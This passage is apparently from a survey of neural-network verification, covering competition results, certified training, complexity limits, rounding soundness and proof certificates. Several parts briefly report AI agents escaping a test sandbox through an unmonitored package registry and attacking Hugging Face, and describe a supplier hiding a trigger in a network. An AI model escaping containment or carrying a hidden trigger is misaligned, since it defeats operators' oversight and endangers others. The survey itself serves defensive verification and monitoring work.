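Second place went to vibecheck, which settled 3,108 and received no penalties for wrong results, while the winner received one. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Although Bak had already built a well-known verifier, the result suggests that programming effort no longer holds verification back, since two people with an agent could nearly match a tool that a large team had developed over years.

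The table shows the winner's results on seven of the benchmarks, taken from Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
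| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

### Why a 94% solve rate does not measure reach

These results do not mean that verifiers can handle 94% of networks, or networks of up to 138 million parameters.

The 94% depends heavily on which questions the benchmarks contain. Almost a third of the instances and more than half of the winner's refutations come from safeNLP, the benchmark of boxes around sentence embeddings, whose networks have only 4,000 parameters. The official score avoids this imbalance by giving every benchmark equal weight, but the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points however little it achieves. On the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN got 100 points although no tool proved a single property.

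The people who choose the benchmarks know what the tools can do. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, and the participants vote on which ones count. Proposers often shrink or simplify a network so that current tools have a chance of verifying it. The proposers of an object-detection benchmark replaced the main part of a standard network with a much smaller one. A benchmark about camera movement in indoor scenes covers shifts of only about a hundredth of a millimetre. These choices are legitimate, because if every tool timed out, the contest could not compare them.

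Selection can also make a benchmark harder, as when the proposers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark removed the images that plain CROWN could already handle. Even so, SuperSimple settled 1,551 instances across the regular track, or 46%. The solve rate therefore reflects a level of difficulty that people chose, and is neither an optimistic nor a pessimistic estimate for a typical network.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but none of the 68 true properties of the drone controller, which has 275. This is largely because the properties differ. Some of the VGG16 properties let only a single pixel vary, so few nodes can switch, while the controller's properties concern stability across a whole region of flight states. The Relusplitter benchmark provides more direct evidence.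 Its program rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more nodes that can switch, which makes it harder to verify.

Size does matter because of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed CROWN bounds for a network whose hidden layer connects 4,096 inputs to 262,144 nodes. That layer's weights take up about 4 GB, but the computation needed almost 27 GB at its peak. Dividing the work between two graphics processors halved the memory per processor. In deeper networks, however, this required using interval bounds in some places, and in one six-layer network the final bounds moved by 750 or more. A second scheme, which divides only the stored weights, cut peak memory by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that during branch-and-bound, most of the memory was used for the adjustable slopes, because every node has its own set, so dividing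 the weights will not be enough.

Tumlin and colleagues can also prove properties of networks that process video or operate on graphs such as power grids, and can prove fairness between applicants. Their tool can also prove what happens when the weights vary instead of the input. For example, storing a layer's weights with 8 bits each to save space changes each weight by up to about 0.2% of the layer's range. For one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, the tool proved for 69 of 100 test images that changes of this size would not alter the label, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

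### What provable robustness costs in accuracy

Engineers can make a network easier to verify through certified training, in which the loss includes a bound on how badly the network could do anywhere near each training image, so training favours weights that give tight bounds. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

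Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness. A radius of 2/255 means every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 2. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet consists of somewhat larger ones in 200.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 s |
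|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider version | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wider version | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Seven layers | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wider version | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

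The guarantee has two drawbacks. First, the network makes more mistakes on unaltered images. Ordinarily trained networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 correctly, compared with 83.54% here and only 57.19% when the training aims at the larger radius. Second, the verifier cannot certify every image that the network gets right. At radius 2/255, the share of images certified is 17.5 percentage points lower than the share classified correctly. These are large losses for protection against changes that most people would hardly notice. Few companies would accept them for a photo app, though someone who expects deliberate attacks might.

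The undecided images also leave each network's robustness known only within a range. At radius 2/255, the seven-layer network classifies between 66.04% and 72.62% of images both correctly and robustly, and the wider version between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wider network may well be the more robust of the two, even though its certified accuracy is lower.

Certified accuracy describes the test images and small regions around them. For a new photograph, an engineer would have to run the verifier again, which could take many minutes. Randomised smoothing works for larger networks, but its guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

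### Transformers and language models

Language models use transformers, which are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. A transformer divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into an embedding. Its attention layers then calculate how much each token should draw on every other one by multiplying two lists of numbers, both of which vary with the input. A ReLU becomes exactly linear when split into two cases, but no finite number of cases makes a product of two varying quantities linear.

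The transformers in the competition are therefore very small. They classify images, have two or three layers, and use a simplified form of normalisation, the step that rescales the numbers between layers. At a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties, while ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs of all 200. ACT's result could be a real advance, but a score on this benchmark is not enough to confirm it. The benchmark's proposers removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, so a faulty program that always answered "proved" would probably also have got full marks. They warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

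For language models, the largest whole-model result seems to be for GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove, for 50 pieces of text, that the model's most likely next token stays the same when every number in every token's embedding may change by up to 0.002. They proved this for 45 texts when they compared that token only with the 20 most likely candidates, and for 20 texts when they compared it with the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. ZonoGPT, a newer method from the group behind the verifier NeuralSAT, is aimed at large GPT models, so a result for a larger model may already exist.

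The GPT-2 result falls short of a strict proof. Zhang and colleagues approximate the model by a linear function near the given text and must bound the error of that approximation. They have a formula for a guaranteed bound, but it is looser, so they estimated the error from samples and doubled the estimate. They call their results sound, and their attacks on 450 combinations of text and radius, some of them on a smaller model, produced no counterexample to a certificate. That is good evidence that doubling was enough in those cases, but a proof would have to rule out any error larger than twice the sampled one.

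The property is also weaker than it sounds. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The region around a text therefore normally contains no other text, a more extreme case of the tiny cubes that Casadio and colleagues tried. Running the model once shows what it predicts for the text in the middle. The certificate would matter if something disturbed the embeddings themselves, but it gives no assurance about rewording.

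Strict proofs exist for parts of language models. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Zhang and colleagues can bound attention with a formula, without sampling. They examined two attention heads, units that each compute their own pattern of attention, which earlier researchers had found to detect repeated words. They tested 60 sentences with a repeated name and proved that, under changes of up to 0.0005, one head's main focus stayed on the same token in all 60. They could prove this for the other head in only one sentence.

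*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) covers larger models, including Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. Researchers often study a language model by training a simpler network to imitate one of its layers. Ladner and Althoff proved upper limits on how far the imitation can differ from the original, one layer at a time, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". To define the possible inputs to each layer, they collected the values that altered sentences produced there and took the smallest convex region containing them. A proof holds for everything in the region, but nobody has proved that every possible altered sentence lands inside it. Linking the layers into a proof about the whole model would require larger regions. For one layer of GPT-2, the region was about five times too small.

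Even a much more powerful verifier would often have to return a counterexample, because the property it was asked to prove is false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21% of cases. Some of those changes may be reasonable, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, but each one disproves the claim that the prediction for that sentence survives a change of synonym.

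## How hard proof is in principle

A verifier that times out today may succeed next year on a faster machine or with a better algorithm, but two kinds of limit apply to every verifier. Some questions may take impractically long to answer in the worst case, and others have no algorithm that answers them in every case.

### What NP-completeness means

A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. For example, when the question is whether a network can violate some property, an input that causes a violation is a certificate. Running the network once on that input confirms the violation, though finding the input may take far longer.

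A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a program can quickly translate every other NP problem into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" here means the time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size rather than exponentially. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

One can show that a problem in NP is NP-complete by translating a known NP-complete problem into it. The usual choice is 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logic formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or".

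### Building a formula into a network

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, works through this formula:

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄)

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not X" becomes 1 − x. Each clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − s),

where s is the sum of the clause's three terms. This equals 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network adds up the clauses, so its output y is the number of true clauses. The inputs 0, 1, 1, 0 give y = 3, so they satisfy the formula.

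But a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is ½, each clause's terms add up to 1½ and every clause counts as true, whatever the formula. So the network needs an extra output for each input x:

z = ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½.

This is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove that no input gives y = 3 with every z equal to 0. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Since the network is not much bigger than the formula, a fast complete verifier would also solve 3SAT quickly. The neural network competition's SAT ReLU benchmark builds on this link between formulas and networks.

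Katz's group published the first proof of NP-completeness in 2017, along with Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the theorem was right but the proof had two gaps. One was in the step meant to exclude inputs such as ½, which used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small number ε. This sum lies between 0 and ε for every x from 0 to 1, not only for x close to 0 or 1, as Katz's group had claimed. The all-½ input therefore passes, which would have made every formula appear satisfiable. Katz's group made their own repair in 2021.

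The other gap was that Katz's group used the counterexample itself as the certificate without showing that it can always be short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on-off pattern, a list of which ReLU nodes are on. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and standard methods quickly find an input that fits or show that there is none. Their argument also supplies the missing bound on the counterexample's length.

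They went on to show that very simple networks are already hard. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, the extended version, gives a network with one hidden layer, which for inputs between 0 and 1 computes

(sum of |x − ½| over all inputs) − (sum of ReLU(1 − s) over all clauses).

With n inputs, the first sum is at most n/2, and reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is zero only if every clause is true. So the output can reach n/2 exactly when the formula can be satisfied. For Bollig's formula, the network needs just 11 ReLU nodes, and the question is whether its output can reach 2. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, when a network's weights can only be zero, one positive value or one negative value. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm proved the same for networks with at most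 four nodes in each layer in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026). So limiting depth, weights or width alone doesn't make the worst case easy.

### Why 300 neurons rarely mean 2³⁰⁰ cases

NP-completeness describes how the worst case grows across a whole family of networks. It gives no running time for any particular one.

Most of the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns of an ACAS Xu network cannot occur, because the network has only five inputs. Each of the 50 nodes in the first layer switches along a flat surface in the five-dimensional input space, and 50 such surfaces cut that space into at most 2,369,936 pieces. Within each piece, the first layer's output is a linear function of the input, so the second layer can cut each piece into at most 2,369,936 smaller ones. The same limit applies to each later layer, so after six layers there are at most about 2 × 10³⁸ patterns. That is about one in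 10⁵² of the conceivable patterns, but still far too many to list.

A property that covers a small region leaves far fewer patterns. If only 20 nodes can switch there, at most 2²⁰ patterns remain, about a million, and branch-and-bound discards many at a time. Bournez and colleagues say that the number of nodes that can switch is the quantity that governs how complete verifiers behave in practice. They also say that their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how verifiers behave on trained networks.

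The hard cases may matter more when the network comes from someone else. A dishonest supplier could pick a secret assignment, write a large formula that the assignment satisfies, and build the formula into a network. The supplier would then know an input that triggers bad behaviour, and a verifier might be unable to find it. NP-completeness rules out a fast method that works on all such formulas, unless every NP problem has one, but it does not guarantee that any particular formula is hard.

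### Where decidable problems end

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer, however long it takes. Checking a fixed feed-forward ReLU network, in which numbers pass through each layer once, is decidable because the network has finitely many patterns of active and inactive units, and checking each pattern is a linear problem. Bollig proves that checking is still decidable for more complicated properties, such as "for every output there is an input that produces it".

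Less is known about how hard verification is when networks use smooth functions in place of ReLU. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, studied networks that may combine ReLU with two common smooth functions, sigmoid and tanh, and with one based on the logarithm. They proved that an algorithm can check all such networks if and only if an algorithm can settle every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. The logician Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether the latter is possible, and in April 2026 Bollig still listed the question as open. The difficulty comes from demanding exact answers. Bournez and colleagues show that if the verifier only has to be right when an output is clearly inside or outside the forbidden region, the problem is NP-complete for all the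 common smooth functions.

Repetition changes the picture much more. Suppose a controller's output becomes its next input, over and over, and someone asks whether it ever enters a forbidden region. Bournez and colleagues proved that even for ReLU networks with four nodes per layer, the difficulty depends on how the question limits the number of steps:

- If the limit is small enough to write out one copy of the network per step, the problem is NP-complete.
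- If the limit is a number like 10³⁰, which is short to write but stands for an enormous number of copies, the problem is NEXP-complete. For problems at this level, mathematicians have proved that no fast method exists.
- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable.

The proof makes a network imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The network stores the tape as one number in base 4, writing 1 for each 0 on the tape and 3 for each 1. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133, which is 31/64. Numbers that start with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and numbers that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. A ReLU network's output can't jump, so it uses the gap between these ranges to change from one response to the other. Multiplying by 4 and dropping the first digit moves the tape along by one place. Most starting points in a box of inputs are not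 valid tapes, so the network uses a fourth number to permanently record whether it has read an invalid digit.

The imitation needs exact arithmetic on numbers with unlimited digits. A 64-bit number holds at most 32 digits in base 4, so a real computer soon runs out of digits to store the tape.

Unlimited input length has a similar effect. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. Bollig proves that no algorithm can tell, for every such network, whether some sequence of some length brings its output to ½. Transformers in their general form can imitate any computer, and Bollig says that researchers have yet to explore for which kinds of transformer the question is decidable. With a fixed limit on length, the question is decidable in principle, because a computer could try every input, but the number of inputs makes this useless in practice. A model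 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

### Rice's theorem and the missing witness

Questions about what a program will do also arise for an AI agent that writes and runs programs. In 1936 Turing proved, in slightly different terms, that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

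Rice's theorem extends this to almost everything people want to know about a program's results. If some programs compute a function with a given property, such as "returns 0 for every input", and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has that property. The theorem assumes a general-purpose programming language and unlimited memory. It doesn't apply to feed-forward ReLU networks. Complete verifiers can decide whether such a network has the property "the output never exceeds 2.5", even though some of these networks have it and others don't.

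Escaping from a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted code, is a behaviour of the running program, not a property of the function it computes. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, therefore argue directly from Turing's result. Given a program Q that escapes and any program M, they construct a new program that simulates M and then runs Q if M stops. The new program escapes exactly when M stops, so an algorithm that recognised every unsafe program would also solve Turing's problem.

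The argument assumes that at least one program, Q, can escape, and that simulating M first neither causes an escape nor stops Q from escaping. Both assumptions are plausible for a machine that lets agents run any program. But the second fails if the sandbox ends every job after an hour, because simulating M may use up the hour before Q can run.

Kang and Kim then compare two kinds of statement. "This program can escape" is a Σ₁ statement, which a single example can prove. The example is an input and a number of steps within which the program escapes, and anyone can check it by running the program. "This program never escapes" is a Π₁ statement, which covers every input and every number of steps, so no single run can prove it. Some safe programs have a finite proof of safety, but no sound proof system has one for all of them. If one did, a computer could search for an escape and for a proof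 of safety side by side, and one search would always succeed, giving an algorithm for deciding safety, which cannot exist.

"This theorem has a proof" is also Σ₁, since one proof is enough to establish it. Kang and Kim use this to compare two events of 2026. In July, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced. In each case, they say, a model proposed candidates and a mechanical check accepted or rejected them. Finding an exploit or a correct proof is conclusive, but failing to find one is not. A failed search wastes only a mathematician's computing time, whereas the defender of a sandbox keeps relying on it because nobody has found a way out.

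A better AI model does not remove this difficulty. Suppose a model proposes attacks on a program and gives up after some computable number of attempts. Kang and Kim prove that it will find no attack on infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, someone could list them in a table, check the table before running the model, and so have an algorithm for deciding safety, which is impossible. The proof works for any computable way of proposing attacks. But it covers all possible programs, and perhaps nobody will ever run any of the ones the model misses.

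Real computers also have finite memory. Kang and Kim accept that a machine with n bits has at most 2ⁿ states, so Turing's theorem strictly doesn't apply to it. They reply that nobody can check that many states, so the defender is no better off. This is a good reason not to rely on testing, but it concerns the amount of computation that checking takes, which, unlike undecidability, varies between systems.

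### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) makes a different argument, about single decisions. He writes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow as one string x, and asks whether a formal theory can prove that x complies.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan assumes that the theory proves only true statements, that a program can list its proofs, and that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed fraction of the strings of that length are compliant. He proves that, for every large enough n, the theory cannot prove that any particular string is both compliant and of complexity above n.

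The proof adapts a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose the theory could prove that a particular string can only be printed by a program of more than n bits, with n equal to a billion. Then a program could search through all proofs, stop at the first one that proves this of some string, and print that string. The program needs a fixed part, say a million bits, plus about 30 bits to write down n. It is therefore about a million bits long, yet it prints a string that supposedly needs more than a billion.

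The theorem is correct, but it does not support Hasan's further conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given complexity. It only rules out proving both that x complies and that x is complex. The obstacle is proving that x is complex, which nobody checking an AI system needs to do. Suppose x contains a camera image full of random noise, a chosen speed of 30 km/h, and a policy that the speed must stay below 50 km/h. The noise can make x as complex as one likes, but comparing 30 with 50 still proves that x complies. As Kang and Kim point out, even a modest theory of arithmetic proves every true instance of a relation that a program can check.

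Hasan's conclusion does hold for some policies that no program can check, such as "the code in this output never escapes". But this already follows from undecidability, without any argument from complexity. As a remedy, he proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which is sensible but works only when the theory can prove compliance.

### From all systems to one system

People sometimes conclude from these theorems that AI systems cannot be verified. The argument runs:

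1. No algorithm decides, for every system of some general kind, whether it is safe.
2. This system is of that kind.
3. So nobody can prove this system safe.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Turing himself proved a factorial program correct 13 years after showing that no algorithm can tell whether every program stops.

Suppose a controller's state x starts between 0 and 1, and each step replaces x with ReLU(½x + 0.3). If x is between 0 and 1, the next value is between 0.3 and 0.8, so the state never exceeds 1, however long the controller runs. This proof uses the invariant "x is between 0 and 1". An invariant is a property that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Kang and Kim describe this as the usual way to prove safety for an unlimited number of steps. The proof here takes only two lines, even though the problem is undecidable for repeated ReLU networks in general.

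Designers can choose a system that has a proof instead of looking for a proof about an arbitrary one. Bournez and colleagues believe that networks which never increase distances would avoid the NEXP-complete and undecidable levels; their hard networks multiply small differences by 4 whenever the tape moves. Engineers can also limit the number of steps. An agent that writes code can be restricted to running programs whose safety proofs a checker has confirmed. This rule rejects some safe programs because they have no proof in the checker's theory, but nobody has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

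Alternatively, engineers can leave the program unproved and surround it with a monitor that blocks forbidden actions. They then have to show that every way out passes through the monitor. Kang and Kim say engineers can check this outright if they can list all the ways out. In July the agents got out through the software-package registry, which the monitor did not cover.

The theorems establish that no single tool can settle every safety question about every program, however good AI models become at finding proofs. A sound verifier for general programs must sometimes answer "unknown" or run forever, even on safe programs. So it makes sense to plan for the proof before building the system, as Kang and Kim recommend, because a system built without one in mind may have no proof that anybody can find.

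Only experiments, not the theorems, can measure how much usefulness people must give up to get a system that is easy to prove things about. In experiments on certified training, for example, networks that were easier to verify made more mistakes.

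## Whether a proof about the model holds for the deployed system

A verifier that returns "proved" has established a theorem about a mathematical function, but an engineer wants to know what a machine will do. Computer scientists and philosophers argued about this difference decades before anyone verified a neural network, and most of what they said applies to networks too.

### The dispute over program proofs

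Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that a written proof is not enough to make people believe a theorem, because published proofs often contain mistakes. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, where an error would probably surface. Proofs about programs get no such attention, because they are long and tedious and each concerns a single program that may soon change. They concluded that these proofs give people little reason for belief, and that a computer printing "verified" after a proof too long to read gives them no more.

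De Millo and his colleagues were right that hardly anyone reads such proofs. The usual reply is that nobody has to if a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step. Many people use the same checker for unrelated proofs, and specialists study its code, so the checker goes through the social process that their 1979 paper describes. But people still have to read the statement of the theorem. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI systems write more of the proofs, so those are what need auditing. She also writes that a proof's worth depends only on who is willing to act on it, which is close to what De Millo and his colleagues thought.

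The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof can guarantee what a physical computer will do. He reasoned that a proof can establish what a program does on an abstract machine, because that machine obeys its rules by definition. But a running program is a physical process, and people can learn about those only from experience.

A proof about a program applies to an idealised machine, and all applied mathematics has the same limitation. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also proves something about an idealised beam. Hoare wrote in 1969 that a proof holds for the running program only if the implementation obeys the axioms. The proof replaces a large empirical question, whether this program will ever go wrong on this machine, with a smaller one, whether the machine carries out its instructions as documented. The smaller question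 is the same for every program on that machine, so people have far more evidence about it.

This has worked in practice. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which attackers spent a long time trying to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter. The formally verified components, among them the operating-system core seL4, withstood the attacks.

Fetzer's argument is still a useful reminder to ask which assumptions connect a given proof to a given machine. For a neural network, the doubtful assumptions concern the machine's arithmetic, the verifier's code and the model of the system's environment.

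### Rounding

A single-precision number, a common format in machine learning, keeps 24 significant binary digits. The number 2²⁴ is 16,777,216, and just above it the format can represent only every second whole number. The machine therefore rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back to 2²⁴, and computes

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0.

A verifier that reasons about exact numbers would prove that (x + 1) − x equals 1 for every x, but a single-precision machine computes 0 when x = 2²⁴. Double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, gives the correct answer for that x. Networks rarely contain numbers that large, but each layer may add up thousands of rounded products, and the errors accumulate.

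Szász and colleagues separate two meanings of "sound" that earlier work had run together:

- A verifier is theoretically sound if, whenever it returns "true", the property holds for the function f computed with unlimited precision.
- It is practically sound if, whenever it returns "true", the property holds for every output that the deployed network can produce.

The second definition must cover "every output" because a parallel processor may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so one input can have several outputs. The result also depends on the number format, the hardware and the software's optimisations.

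Some verifiers already allow for rounding by widening their intervals. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, computed from left to right in single precision, such a verifier would place 2²⁴ + 1 between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and the whole sum between 0 and 2. That interval contains both the exact answer, 1, and the machine's result, 0. But if the verifier adds the terms in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, nothing needs rounding and it gets exactly 1. This bound is correct for the exact sum but excludes the 0 that a machine using the first order would return. Szász and colleagues prove that interval methods can bound the machine's result if the order that gives the most extreme value is known, but a long sum has an enormous number of possible orders.

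They also built networks whose behaviour changes with the environment they run in, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks, so none of those verifiers is practically sound. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would still analyse f and not the deployed network.

A robustness proof can fail to hold for the deployed system even when nobody has altered the trained network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested networks exactly as they had trained them to be robust. They ran each network with several standard implementations of the same layers. For each implementation, they found an image that a complete verifier certified as robust and a second image, within the permitted distance of the first, that the implementation labelled differently. To find these pairs,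 though, they had to adjust the brightness of images until the proof only just succeeded.

So in an honestly trained network, rounding is mainly a problem for proofs with almost no margin. The engineer can ask the verifier to prove that the score for "dog" exceeds every other score by at least 0.001, rather than just that it is the highest. The proof then holds for the deployed network if she can also prove that rounding never changes the difference between two scores by as much as 0.001. If the network comes from an untrusted supplier, she can't rely on a typical error measured in tests, because Szász and colleagues show that the deployed network can differ from the theoretical one by any amount.

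One remedy is to make the verifier model the machine's arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) takes this approach for one family of methods. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes much more computation than theoretical soundness.

Another option is to change the arithmetic. In fixed-point arithmetic, every number is a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Adding these numbers works like adding whole numbers, so the order makes no difference as long as the total fits in the machine. Multiplication still rounds, but by no more than one step, and a verifier can add up those errors. Szász and colleagues mention this as a route to practically sound verification, and Jia and Rinard similarly suggest quantised networks, which restrict values to a limited set of levels. The developer then has to deploy exactly the network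 she verified, show that no sum overflows, and accept any accuracy lost to the coarser numbers, which seems reasonable for a small controller.

### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is itself a large program and may contain mistakes. In the 2026 competition's regular track, Ladner and colleagues counted results that were wrong or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one such result. Agate, an unfinished tool by a single developer, had 955. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox two, while CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each.

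These counts mix two faults of very different importance. If a tool reports a violation but cannot produce it, an engineer loses some time, whereas a false proof may lead engineers to deploy an unsafe network. The organisers notice a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample, so a tool with no recorded errors may still have made some.

Rounding makes it hard even to decide what counts as a counterexample. Suppose a property requires the output to stay below 2.5, and the largest value the output ever reaches is 2.49995. The property is true, but earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell slightly short of violating the property, within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, one tool could have earned points for proving this property and another for refuting it.

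Under the 2026 rule, the input has to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property exactly, any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the input still gets its points, but no other tool loses any. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since a borderline case could come out differently on another machine.

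Test problems with known answers can expose false proofs. The SAT ReLU benchmark from VNN-COMP, a neural network verification competition, encodes 50 logic formulas that can be satisfied and 50 that cannot. *SoundnessBench* (2024) uses networks trained to contain counterexamples that the usual attacks miss. It revealed bugs in three well-established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench instance in that year's contest had a counterexample, so a verifier that reported a proof for one probably had a bug. But SoundnessBench's networks are fairly small, and a verifier that passes may still fail on other operations or larger models.

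Instead of testing the verifier, people can make it hand over its proof. The two-node network from earlier shows how this works. It computes

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the claim is that f never exceeds 2.5 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Where both ReLUs are on, f equals 2x₁, so a counterexample would need 2x₁ > 2.5. The inputs satisfy x₁ ≤ 1, and multiplying that by 2 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, a contradiction. For this case, the certificate only has to record the multiplier 2. The full certificate lists the four combinations of on and off, with multipliers for each. A checker confirms that the list leaves out no combination, then multiplies and adds. A classical theorem, Farkas' lemma, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

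*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes certificates of this kind made of exact fractions, which can be checked without rounding and without trusting the solver that found them. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, however, that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point numbers, so rounding could affect its result too.

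According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), using a separate checker to check a verifier's proofs helps only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees. The paper describes verifying a mature verifier directly as nearly infeasible, and reports the first checker for neural-network proofs that has itself been proved correct.

The main obstacle is the size of the proofs, because branch-and-bound may produce a vast number of cases. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues removed facts that the verifier had derived but the proof did not need (*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, 2025). Their best method shortened proofs by 37% to 82% and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The competition does not yet require certificates, though Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a long-term goal.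 This would be a large improvement, because a false "proved" would then fail the check even if no tool could find the counterexample.

A certificate still concerns the function f, so it does not account for rounding in the deployed network. Somebody also has to confirm that the certified weights are the ones running in the product. Ammann lists this check among the programme's open problems, because a regulator who receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe it applies to the right system.

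### A model of the world

To prove that aircraft guided by a collision-avoidance network will avoid each other, one needs a mathematical description of how the aircraft move as well as a proof about the network's scores.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed making such descriptions part of every safety argument for powerful AI. A "guaranteed safe" system in their sense has three parts:

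- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, and supplies a certificate that others can audit.

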